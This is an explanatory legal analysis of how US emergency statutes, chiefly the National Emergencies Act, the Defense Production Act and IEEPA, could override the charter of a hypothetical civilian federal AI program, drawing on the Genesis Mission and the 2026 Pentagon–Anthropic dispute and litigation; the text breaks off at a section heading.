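# Emergency legal powers that could override a civilian AI program's charter

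## What a civilian charter is, and how emergency law reaches it

Most of a US president's emergency powers come from statutes. Over two centuries, Congress has passed laws that let a president do things in a war or crisis that ordinary law would not allow, such as making factories fill military orders first, freezing foreign property, and calling up reservists. In the 1970s a Senate committee found more than 470 such powers in the federal code, according to The Preamble's plain-language guide, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Some require a formal declaration of emergency, but the president can use others at any time. These powers matter to a government program meant to build advanced AI for civilian purposes only, because even if Congress promises in one statute that the program will stay civilian, a power it granted decades earlier in another statute may still apply.

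A charter is the statute that creates a public program and sets out what the program may and may not do. The civilian firewall is the part of the charter that bars weapons work, military direction or military use. Congress wrote civilian charters for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and for NASA in 1958. An override is any lawful or purportedly lawful act that makes the program do what its charter forbids, or stops it from doing what the charter requires. Examples would be an order to train a model to choose bombing targets, or an order to stop publishing research that the charter requires the program to publish. The definition includes purportedly lawful acts because officials may obey an unlawful order for a year before a court stops them.

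### The nearest real program

No federal statute yet creates a civilian program to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The closest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched on November 24, 2025, by executive order, a president's written instruction to the executive branch. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) cites no founding statute, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It makes the Energy Secretary responsible for carrying out the mission and gives general leadership to the White House science adviser.

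The Secretary's main job under the order is to run the American Science and Security Platform, which pools the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, AI agents and models for particular sciences. Trump gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

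Much of that is civilian science, but nothing in the order separates it from national security work. Trump named "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources to combine, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, and told the Secretary to meet security requirements that fit the platform's "national security and competitiveness mission". When the Department of Energy (2025) announced the launch, it listed stronger national security among the aims. The department is a civilian agency that also builds the country's nuclear weapons. So a president who wanted Genesis to do weapons research would have nothing to override. The Secretary already revises the list of challenges every year to match the administration's priorities. The order gives nobody a right to sue over it, and a later president could change or cancel it by signing a new one.

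### The Laboratory, and two ways to reach it

Suppose Congress did pass a charter creating a civilian federal agency, here called the Laboratory. A private contractor operates its site and employs most of its researchers, as contractors do at most of the Energy Department's laboratories. A commercial cloud company supplies its computing, and some of the staff are foreign nationals. The charter forbids weapons work.

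A president can instruct the agency's head and federal employees without a statute that compels them, because they belong to the executive branch. The Genesis order is a long series of such instructions, most of which begin "The Secretary shall". The obstacle at the Laboratory is the charter, because an official who starts weapons work there breaks the law unless the president can point to another statute, or to a constitutional power, that prevails over it.

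The contractor and the cloud company, by contrast, are private parties, and the government usually gets what it wants from them by agreement. Trump told the Energy Secretary to bring outside partners into Genesis through cooperative research agreements, user facility partnerships and similar arrangements, all of which a company can decline. If the Laboratory's cloud company declines, the president needs a law that makes refusal illegal. President Harry Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

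Compulsion needs a statute, but it may still be the easier route for a president facing a firewall. The charter binds the Laboratory but not the cloud company that supplies it, unless Congress drafted it with suppliers in mind. An order that the company serve a military customer first would not require anyone at the Laboratory to work on weapons, but it would leave the Laboratory without the computing it needs to train models and do what its charter requires. The government can also restrict which technology the foreign researchers may see without giving the Laboratory's scientists any new task.

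### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Many of the statutes that a president could use against the Laboratory are available only during a national emergency, which the president declares under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Congress wrote the Act because it had lost track of which emergencies were still in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) traces it to a Senate committee set up to consider ending an emergency that Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee expected to find only that emergency but found four, including one from a postal strike in 1970. The Act ended the old emergencies and set a procedure for declaring new ones.

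To start the procedure, the president proclaims an emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it. Neither the Act nor most of the statutes that a declaration activates define "emergency". In practice, presidents borrow wording from the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In August 2026, for instance, Trump found in the White House's *DECLARING A NATIONAL EMERGENCY TO SECURE* (2026) that foreign-made equipment for the electric grid was "an unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source largely abroad. The Laboratory's cloud company will almost certainly run on chips from abroad, and a president could describe those chips in nearly the same words.

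Declaring a national emergency does not by itself let officials use emergency powers. Under the U.S. Code, they may not use one "unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law" that he means to rely on. This is the Act's most useful constraint, since it puts the claimed legal basis on the public record, where a court can test it. Its weakness is that the president may name the provisions later, in a new order under an old declaration. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list from a legal institute at New York University, includes an example. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and was still using it in April 2026, when he issued five determinations under the Defense Production Act in one day.

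A president who wanted to act against an AI program might therefore not need to declare a new emergency. An emergency over malicious cyber activity has been in effect since 2015, and one over the information technology supply chain since 2019. The Brennan Center lists President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, as an amendment to the cyber emergency.

The president must also keep a file of significant orders and tell Congress every six months what the emergency has cost. Each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency every six months. Congress has mostly ignored this clause, which both houses seem to read as permitting a vote rather than requiring one. The Congressional Research Service found that one Senate committee met twice in 1980 about the Iran emergency, but found no public record of another such discussion until 2005.

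An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a continuation notice in the 90 days before. The drafters meant this as a backstop, but renewal has become routine. In the 2024 notice for the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks, reprinted in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, the stated reason is that "the terrorist threat continues". Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported the latest renewal in September 2026. The oldest emergency still in force was declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis.

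### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

The president can end an emergency by proclamation. The National Emergencies Act, as passed in 1976, also let Congress end one by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house and never goes to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a deportation decision that the House had cancelled on its own vote, the Supreme Court held that any action with the force of legislation must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. That also ruled out concurrent resolutions of this kind, so in 1985 Congress replaced the one in the Act with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Opponents now need two-thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

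The Congressional Research Service counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency that members of Congress had introduced by February 2025. One had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The Act sets a fairly quick timetable for a vote, with 15 days for the committee and three for the floor, but each house can set it aside because it controls its own rules. The House passed rules doing so for the border emergency in 2019 and the pandemic emergency in 2021.

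A successful resolution applies only going forward. Under the Act, ending an emergency does not affect "any action taken or proceeding pending" on the date it ends, or any duty that has already fallen due. If the Laboratory had handed a trained model to the Pentagon under an emergency order, ending the emergency would not undo the transfer.

### The border wall emergency of 2019

The first hard test of the 1985 version came on February 15, 2019, when Trump declared an emergency at the southern border. Congress had just given him $1.375 billion for barriers, far less than he had asked for, and he wanted to move roughly $6.7 billion more from other accounts. Up to $3.6 billion of that was to come from military construction, under a statute that lets the Defense Secretary, in a declared emergency, start construction projects that support the armed forces. That September the Pentagon postponed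 127 construction projects to free the money. The rest, up to $2.5 billion from Pentagon counter-drug funds and about $600 million from a Treasury forfeiture fund, did not depend on the declaration.

The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed, 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution on March 15. Eleven days later the House voted 248–181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Six months later a second resolution passed the Senate 54–41 and the House 236–174. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate's vote to override failed, 53–36. Under the 1976 text, the first pair of votes would have ended the emergency in March.

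The emergency ended instead on January 20, 2021, when Biden took office and terminated it by proclamation. Trump reinstated it on the day he returned to office, four years later. This is the most instructive case for the Laboratory because Trump used an emergency to spend money on a purpose that Congress had just declined to fund. Majorities in both houses voted twice to end the emergency but could not override his vetoes. However, the wall had its own appropriation, and no statute expressly prohibited building more of it. A firewall would give a court a firmer basis for ruling against the government.

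Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, treats 2019 as a break in practice. Before then, presidents had declared only five emergencies outside IEEPA, all in response to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counted executive orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency", also excluding IEEPA, and found that Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any predecessor had in four or eight years. The count is crude because it includes minor follow-up orders and misses emergency actions by agencies, but the gap is too large for these flaws to explain.

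About 50 emergencies are in force. The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026, and its status notes support a figure close to 50, not counting the August declaration on grid equipment. An exact count is hard because some emergencies have no clear end date. For example, nobody seems to have ended or renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency, which should have lapsed in 2010 under the anniversary rule.

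Reformers want to reverse the default so that emergencies expire unless Congress votes to extend them. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bipartisan bill, would have set the limit at 30 days. A House committee approved it unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. In November 2026, Somin (2026) was still arguing for limits in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, writing that presidents have tried to turn these powers into "blank checks".

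### What courts will review

Judges have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency is real. Many treat that as a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Diamond points out that this leaves a gap, since nearly 100 emergency provisions require only a declaration. If a court will not examine the declaration, it may have nothing to review under those provisions.

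Courts are far more willing to ask whether a statute grants the power that the president claims. Under the major questions doctrine, they want clear words from Congress before they read a statute to grant a power of vast importance, though general phrases might be enough for a routine measure.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* that only three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result without it. The Laboratory's lawyers could therefore expect courts to take the doctrine seriously if a president relied on a vague phrase to conscript the whole program. They could expect much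 less help from it against a narrow order that a statute plainly allows.

### Powers that need no declaration

Several of the powers most likely to touch an AI program sit outside the National Emergencies Act altogether:

- The government can place a rated order under the Defense Production Act, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other work. It can also make an allocation, a decision under the same Act on who receives materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions.
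- The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter, a notice telling one company that a named item now needs an export license.
- The Patent Office can issue a secrecy order, which stops a patent from issuing and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention.
- Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear weapons and nuclear material information, is secret without anyone having classified it. No official has to act at all.

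Each of these has its own trigger, usually a finding about national defense or security. None depends on a national emergency, so Congress gets no scheduled vote on ending one. A charter that protected the Laboratory only "during a national emergency" would not cover any of them.

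## The Defense Production Act and compelled work for the military

The Laboratory's cloud company can ordinarily turn down a Pentagon contract, but doing so can be a crime under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that arms factories could get steel and aluminum ahead of civilian manufacturers. It has renewed the Act many times since, and three of the original seven titles remain. Title I gives the government the power to compel companies. The government uses Title III to pay companies to expand, and Title VII, among other things, to collect information from them.

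### How a rated order works

Under section 101 in Title I of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4511), the president can give priority to any contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", without declaring an emergency or showing that the Pentagon first tried to buy on the open market. The Act's definition of national defense includes military production, energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have delegated most of this authority to cabinet departments. The Commerce Department covers industrial goods and services that no other department handles, which would include cloud computing. For a military program, the Defense Secretary determines that the work qualifies, so in practice the department buying the work also decides that it is eligible for priority.

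A contracting officer turns an ordinary purchase order into a rated order by adding a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying the order for national defense use. A DX rating, which the Pentagon reserves for its most urgent programs, takes priority over a DO rating, and both take priority over unrated orders. The supplier has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers when it needs their goods to fill the order, so a rating on computing time could reach a chipmaker. Most rated orders are routine, and the Pentagon estimates that it places about 300,000 a year. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government already uses them to buy software and IT services.

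A company cannot avoid the priority requirement by declining the contract, because the president can also "require acceptance and performance" from anyone he finds capable of doing the work. Because the Act makes an exception for employment contracts, the Pentagon could not order a researcher at the Laboratory to stay in the job, though it could place a rated order with the private contractor that runs the site.

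Companies can still refuse on a few grounds, which the Commerce Department lists in its regulations at 15 C.F.R. 700.13. A company must turn down an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, but it then has to offer the earliest date it can manage, and commitments to customers without a rating are no excuse. It may also turn down an order if:

- the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
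- the company does not supply the item or perform the service;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

These three grounds are only defaults. Commerce can direct a company to accept the order anyway.

Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large cloud company, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction. The newest rules under the Act include the same offense. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) describes how the Interior Department took over the Energy Department's regulations for rated energy orders in December, after changes in which departments hold the president's delegated powers.

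Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything it does or fails to do as a result of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued a planemaker for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, after officials had pressed the company to put military orders first. A federal appeals court overturned a jury award of about $25 million and held that even informal government pressure could excuse the delay. The Laboratory would be in the airline's position if its cloud company broke their contract to fill a rated order, and it could not recover its losses from the company.

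Section 707 gives a company a defense against lawsuits but no right to have the government pay its costs. The Supreme Court held this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when it refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange for their settlements with injured veterans. The companies had produced the herbicide under compulsory contracts.

### Allocation, the broader and less tested power

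The second half of section 101 lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he thinks the national defense requires. A rated order makes the government a customer whose order comes first, whereas an allocation lets it decide how a company divides its output among all its customers. Under the Commerce regulations, officials can tell a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, to take or stop a particular action, or to supply no more than a set amount for a given use.

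During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration copper, aluminum and other materials between military and civilian factories. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act to steer medical supplies, vaccines and test kits toward the domestic market. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who describes the wording of the allocation power as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Baker also found that officials have barely used allocation since Korea. Judges therefore have very little precedent to work from.

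Congress put one real limit on Title I. The president may not use it to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military cannot meet its needs any other way without badly disrupting the civilian market. This limit applies only to control of a whole civilian market, and the Pentagon places its thousands of ordinary rated orders without any such finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) therefore overstates the limit when it describes the finding as a condition on all of Title I. The limit also refers to a "material", so a government lawyer could argue that it does not cover computing time, which is a service.

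### Money and information

Under Title III, the president can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defense, and companies can refuse. In October 2026, Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, as reported in the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

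Title III money could weaken a civilian program even if the government never gave the program an order. The Pentagon could pay the Laboratory's cloud company to build data centers for military use, and the company might then put its engineers and its next delivery of chips there. Nonprofit research corporations can also get Title III loans, so the contractor that runs the Laboratory could be eligible if it were a nonprofit. But Congress has more control here than under Title I, because it has to appropriate the funds, and purchases or subsidies above $50 million for one industrial shortfall currently need an act of Congress.

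Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including a power to gather information. Biden used that power in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, safety test results and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The order did not require any developer to train or sell a model, but Republicans in Congress still called it overreach. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order did set a precedent that the Act covers AI, which makes it harder for a company to argue that Title I cannot apply to AI at all.

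Title VII also covers voluntary agreements, under which competing firms can plan production together with government approval. In June 2026 Trump told the Defense Secretary that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* connects this finding with munitions and supply chains. The wording matches the section on voluntary agreements. News reports that a president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" often refer to a step like this or to a subsidy, so the phrase alone does not show whether he has compelled anyone.

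### The threat of February 24, 2026

Until 2026, disputes about Title I were mostly about who got a product first or how much they got. In February of that year the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Act to change what a company's product could be used for.

The company was Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company until that Friday to accept the wording, and said he could otherwise compel it under the Defense Production Act.

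Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published his analysis the next day. Hegseth had not explained which power he meant, but a threat to compel a sale pointed to Title I. Rozenshtein mainly argues that Title I covers very different demands, and that the government's case weakens the further a demand moves from early access to something the company already sells. The Laboratory could face the same range of demands through its suppliers. Suppose that, besides renting computing time, it licenses a commercial developer's model to help its scientists write code and read papers, under terms that bar military use.

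### Computing time ahead of other customers

The Pentagon would probably win a dispute over a rated order to the Laboratory's cloud provider. A cloud company sells computing time to thousands of customers, so it could not refuse the order by claiming that it does not perform the service. Suppose the company rents out all of its 100,000 chips, 60,000 of them to the Laboratory. A rated order for 50,000 would force it to take at least 10,000 from the Laboratory, even if it took every chip from everyone else. It might well prefer to take all 50,000 from the Laboratory, a single government customer, to keep its commercial clients happy. With an allocation, officials could require the company to cut the Laboratory's contract.

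The Laboratory could seek its own rating, since civilian agencies also place rated orders. Someone would first have to determine that its work promotes the national defense. The definition of national defense is broad enough that research on the power grid might qualify. But a program whose charter forbids weapons work will have trouble getting priority over a weapons program, particularly when the Defense Secretary requests priority for the weapons program.

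An extreme version of the demand would be easier to challenge. If officials took over the distribution of computing time across the country, a court might require the scarcity finding. It might also ask, under the major questions doctrine, whether Congress had clearly given the president control over a whole industry. The doctrine would help little against a rated order for a fixed number of chips, because Congress wrote section 101 to give military customers priority. The firewall would not help much either, because the order would go to the supplier.

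### An existing model without its use limits

The Pentagon might want the developer's model unchanged, but without the ban on military use. This was the most likely reading of Hegseth's demand. Both sides would have a serious argument, and the outcome would depend on whether the limits are part of the product or just terms of sale.

The government would argue that the product is the same because the model's weights and capabilities don't change, only the contract. If the developer objected that the Pentagon had refused its regular terms of sale, Commerce could direct the developer to accept the order anyway. The government could also use the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. A condition that the military may use the model for any lawful purpose fits those words.

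The developer would reply that it sells access under a set of rules and offers no one a model without them, so the Pentagon is asking for a service the company does not perform. The regulations lend this argument some support, because they forbid a company to treat rated orders worse than comparable unrated ones, for instance by charging more. This suggests that a rated customer is supposed to get the ordinary terms sooner, not special terms.

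Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government. That seems right as a reading of the text, although a judge could reasonably hesitate to let officials decide what a military may do with an AI model under a power they once used to ration copper.

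The answer could change if the limits came from Congress. Suppose the Laboratory had trained the model itself and the cloud company only hosted it. The company would have no right to sell the model to anyone, and the ban on military use would be federal law rather than company policy. The Pentagon would need a court to hold that the general terms of the 1950 Act override a specific prohibition in the charter. Anthropic had no comparable statute to rely on. Rozenshtein argues that the underlying problem was Congress's failure to set rules for military AI, which left Anthropic and the Pentagon to fight over a contract.

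### A retrained model

The most ambitious demand would be for the developer to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses military tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and lawyers disagree about whether Title I covers new products.

According to Baker, Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, read Title I broadly, as letting the government order a company to supply things outside its normal line of business. This reading has some support in practice, since in March 2020 Trump ordered his health secretary to require General Motors, a carmaker, to accept contracts for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a specialist firm, so the order never produced a court ruling. The Act's definition of "services" also includes the development of a critical technology item, and the government could argue that retraining fits that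 description.

Baker thinks the text does not support the broad view. He writes that if Congress had meant to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". His reading fits the major questions doctrine and the default rule in the Commerce regulations, which allows a company to reject an order for something it does not supply.

The closest court cases come from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that courts use to fill procedural gaps. The Defense Production Act gives the government an express power to compel, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. But the objection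 to making a company build something at odds with its own product would come up again.

The developer could also challenge forced retraining under the First Amendment. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, the government would be making the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation of content as protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends, so the argument would be risky to depend on.

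The government's case for forced retraining is weak overall, and an order to retrain would be hard to enforce. Because of the exception for employment contracts, the researchers who know how to retrain the model could resign. A resentful team could also do the job badly in ways a judge would struggle to detect.

A company might still comply with an order. Bullock expected that Anthropic, faced with a formal order and criminal penalties, would comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. An official may not even need to issue the order. As Baker writes, "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result." Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth met Amodei.

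### The supply-chain risk designation

Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth then set out to make the military and all its suppliers stop buying from the company, rather than use the Defense Production Act to compel it to sell to the military.

In a social media post on February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then posted that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk to national security. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither post cited any legal authority. The formal letters followed on March 3. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems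 within 180 days.

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier from its purchasing when the supplier's products could be used for sabotage or spying. Even before the designation, Rozenshtein had noticed that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for products the military cannot do without.

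Two statutes were in play, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on Pentagon purchases for sensitive systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: for Anthropic | April 8: against Anthropic |
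| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: against Anthropic, 2–1 |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Section 4713 extends this to "any person", so no one had to prove in Washington that Anthropic was hostile to the United States.

### What the two courts decided

In California, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation and the wider orders of late February and early March. In those orders, Trump and Hegseth had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and had barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even non-military business. Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. By the summer the government had handed over the documents meant to justify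 its actions. Lin ruled for Anthropic again in August, writing in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the "record is slim". Having seen the documents, she gave the Pentagon's national security claims little deference.

The D.C. Circuit judges were much more deferential from the start. On April 8, they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The court did agree to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reviewed the designation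 in early June and kept it.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the summary of the opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its own or its contractors' systems created the kind of risk the statute covers. The majority also found no constitutional violation.

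The ruling could matter well beyond Anthropic. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less sure of their position.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's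 Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

No court has ruled on Hegseth's original threat, so it is as unclear as it was in February whether the government can use Title I to remove an AI model's use limits. The dispute showed that a president who doubts his power to compel a supplier can punish it instead, and that one federal appeals court will give him considerable latitude to do so.

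This second method may be more dangerous for the Laboratory. Trump's February order went to every federal agency. If the model developer refused to drop its ban on military use and the president retaliated with a similar order, the Laboratory, as a federal agency, would have to stop using the model and any research tools built on it, even though neither the Laboratory nor its charter was the target. Section 4713 also lets the head of any executive agency exclude a risky supplier from that agency's purchases, so the president could pressure the Laboratory's head to do so. A cloud company with large defense contracts might also drop the Laboratory as a customer long before any formal threat, if hosting a program with a civilian firewall began to look politically risky.

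### When the Act expires

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress let the temporary parts, including Title I, lapse at the end of September 2025, when government funding also lapsed. It revived them on November 12 in a stopgap funding law that ran to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). For about six weeks, the government could not issue new rated orders under the Act. Section 707's protection from contract liability is permanent and did not lapse.

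Congress later moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11, 2026. The second change was a one-sentence amendment (Congressional Record, 2026) in another stopgap law, which the Senate passed 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed the law in early September, which kept Title III in force for the refinery funding in October.

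The Act is now set to expire on December 11, 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that members of Congress expected another stopgap funding law, lasting until February or March. Both recent stopgap laws extended the Act, and the next one probably will too, though Congress must include the extension explicitly.

Each time the Defense Production Act is due to expire, a member of Congress who wanted to protect civilian AI programs could demand a change to Title I in return for supporting renewal. But Congress has been renewing the Act through one-line amendments to bills it must pass to keep the government open, and hardly anyone votes against those bills over the Act.

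The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would revise the Act by extending it to September 30, 2031 and narrowing Title I. The president could use the priority power only to deal with a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the federal disaster relief law, or a public health emergency declared by the health secretary. These conditions would add to the existing ones. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The bill will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

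The new conditions would rule out some routine uses of Title I in peacetime. They would do much less to stop a president who wanted the Laboratory's computing time, because he could rely on an emergency already in force, such as the one over malicious cyber activity.

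## Emergency economic powers and export controls

The emergency over malicious cyber activity already gives a president further powers under IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, which Congress passed in 1977. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date, so Congress gets no regular chance to bargain over its terms. It covers dealings with foreigners, and the Laboratory would have many through its foreign researchers, partner institutes abroad, overseas users and imported chips.

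### What IEEPA requires and what it grants

Section 1701 of the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* lets a president act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must declare a national emergency over that threat, may use the powers only to deal with it, and must make a new declaration for any new threat. Presidents weaken this last requirement by describing their emergencies broadly. For example, when Trump acted against the video app TikTok in August 2020, he relied on the 2019 emergency over the information technology supply chain.

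A president who wanted to restrict the Laboratory could point to Chinese spies trying to steal its models, or to foreign hackers using them. He would have more trouble justifying the restrictions if his real complaint was domestic, for instance that the Laboratory refused to help the Pentagon.

After declaring an emergency, the president can use section 1702 to investigate a transaction, block it during the investigation, or regulate, compel, cancel or forbid it. The transaction must involve "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Courts have read "any interest" broadly, so a foreigner does not need to own the property outright.

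Anyone who willfully disobeys the order faces up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from lawsuits for doing so. If someone challenges the order in court, the government can show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the challenger.

Using these powers, a president could forbid the Laboratory from paying a partner institute in France, continuing to serve users in India, or using medical records licensed from a foreign hospital. The president could also stop the cloud company from importing chips, though a foreign interest in the chips would be harder to find once the company had paid for them and owned them. Each of these orders could override the charter. For example, if the charter required the Laboratory to cooperate with foreign scientists, an IEEPA order could prevent that cooperation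 without assigning anyone to military work.

### Why IEEPA cannot conscript the staff

In practice, presidents have exercised the power to compel by ordering transfers of foreign property. To end the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981, President Jimmy Carter ordered American banks to transfer frozen Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). An American researcher's labor is not foreign property, and neither is a model that the Laboratory trained and owns by itself, so these transfers are weak precedent for ordering the Laboratory's American staff to build a weapon.

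A jointly owned model would be a harder case. If a British university owned a share of the weights, a government lawyer could argue that the president may compel their "transfer" or "use", since both words appear in section 1702. The president would still have to explain how giving the model to the Pentagon would address a foreign threat, and a court would probably be skeptical of such a novel reading. But the argument is not frivolous, and the Laboratory could avoid it by keeping full ownership of its models.

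IEEPA normally lets a president freeze foreign property without taking ownership of it. After the September 11 attacks, Congress added an exception for when the United States is fighting a war or has come under foreign attack. The president can then confiscate the property of any foreign person, organization or country that he determines planned, aided or took part in the hostilities, and give it to any agency he chooses. The notes to the United States Code's *Presidential authorities* list a 2003 order confiscating Iraqi property. At the Laboratory, this power would cover a hostile government's computers or data. It would not cover an uninvolved ally's property or anything that belonged only to Americans.

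### The exemption for information

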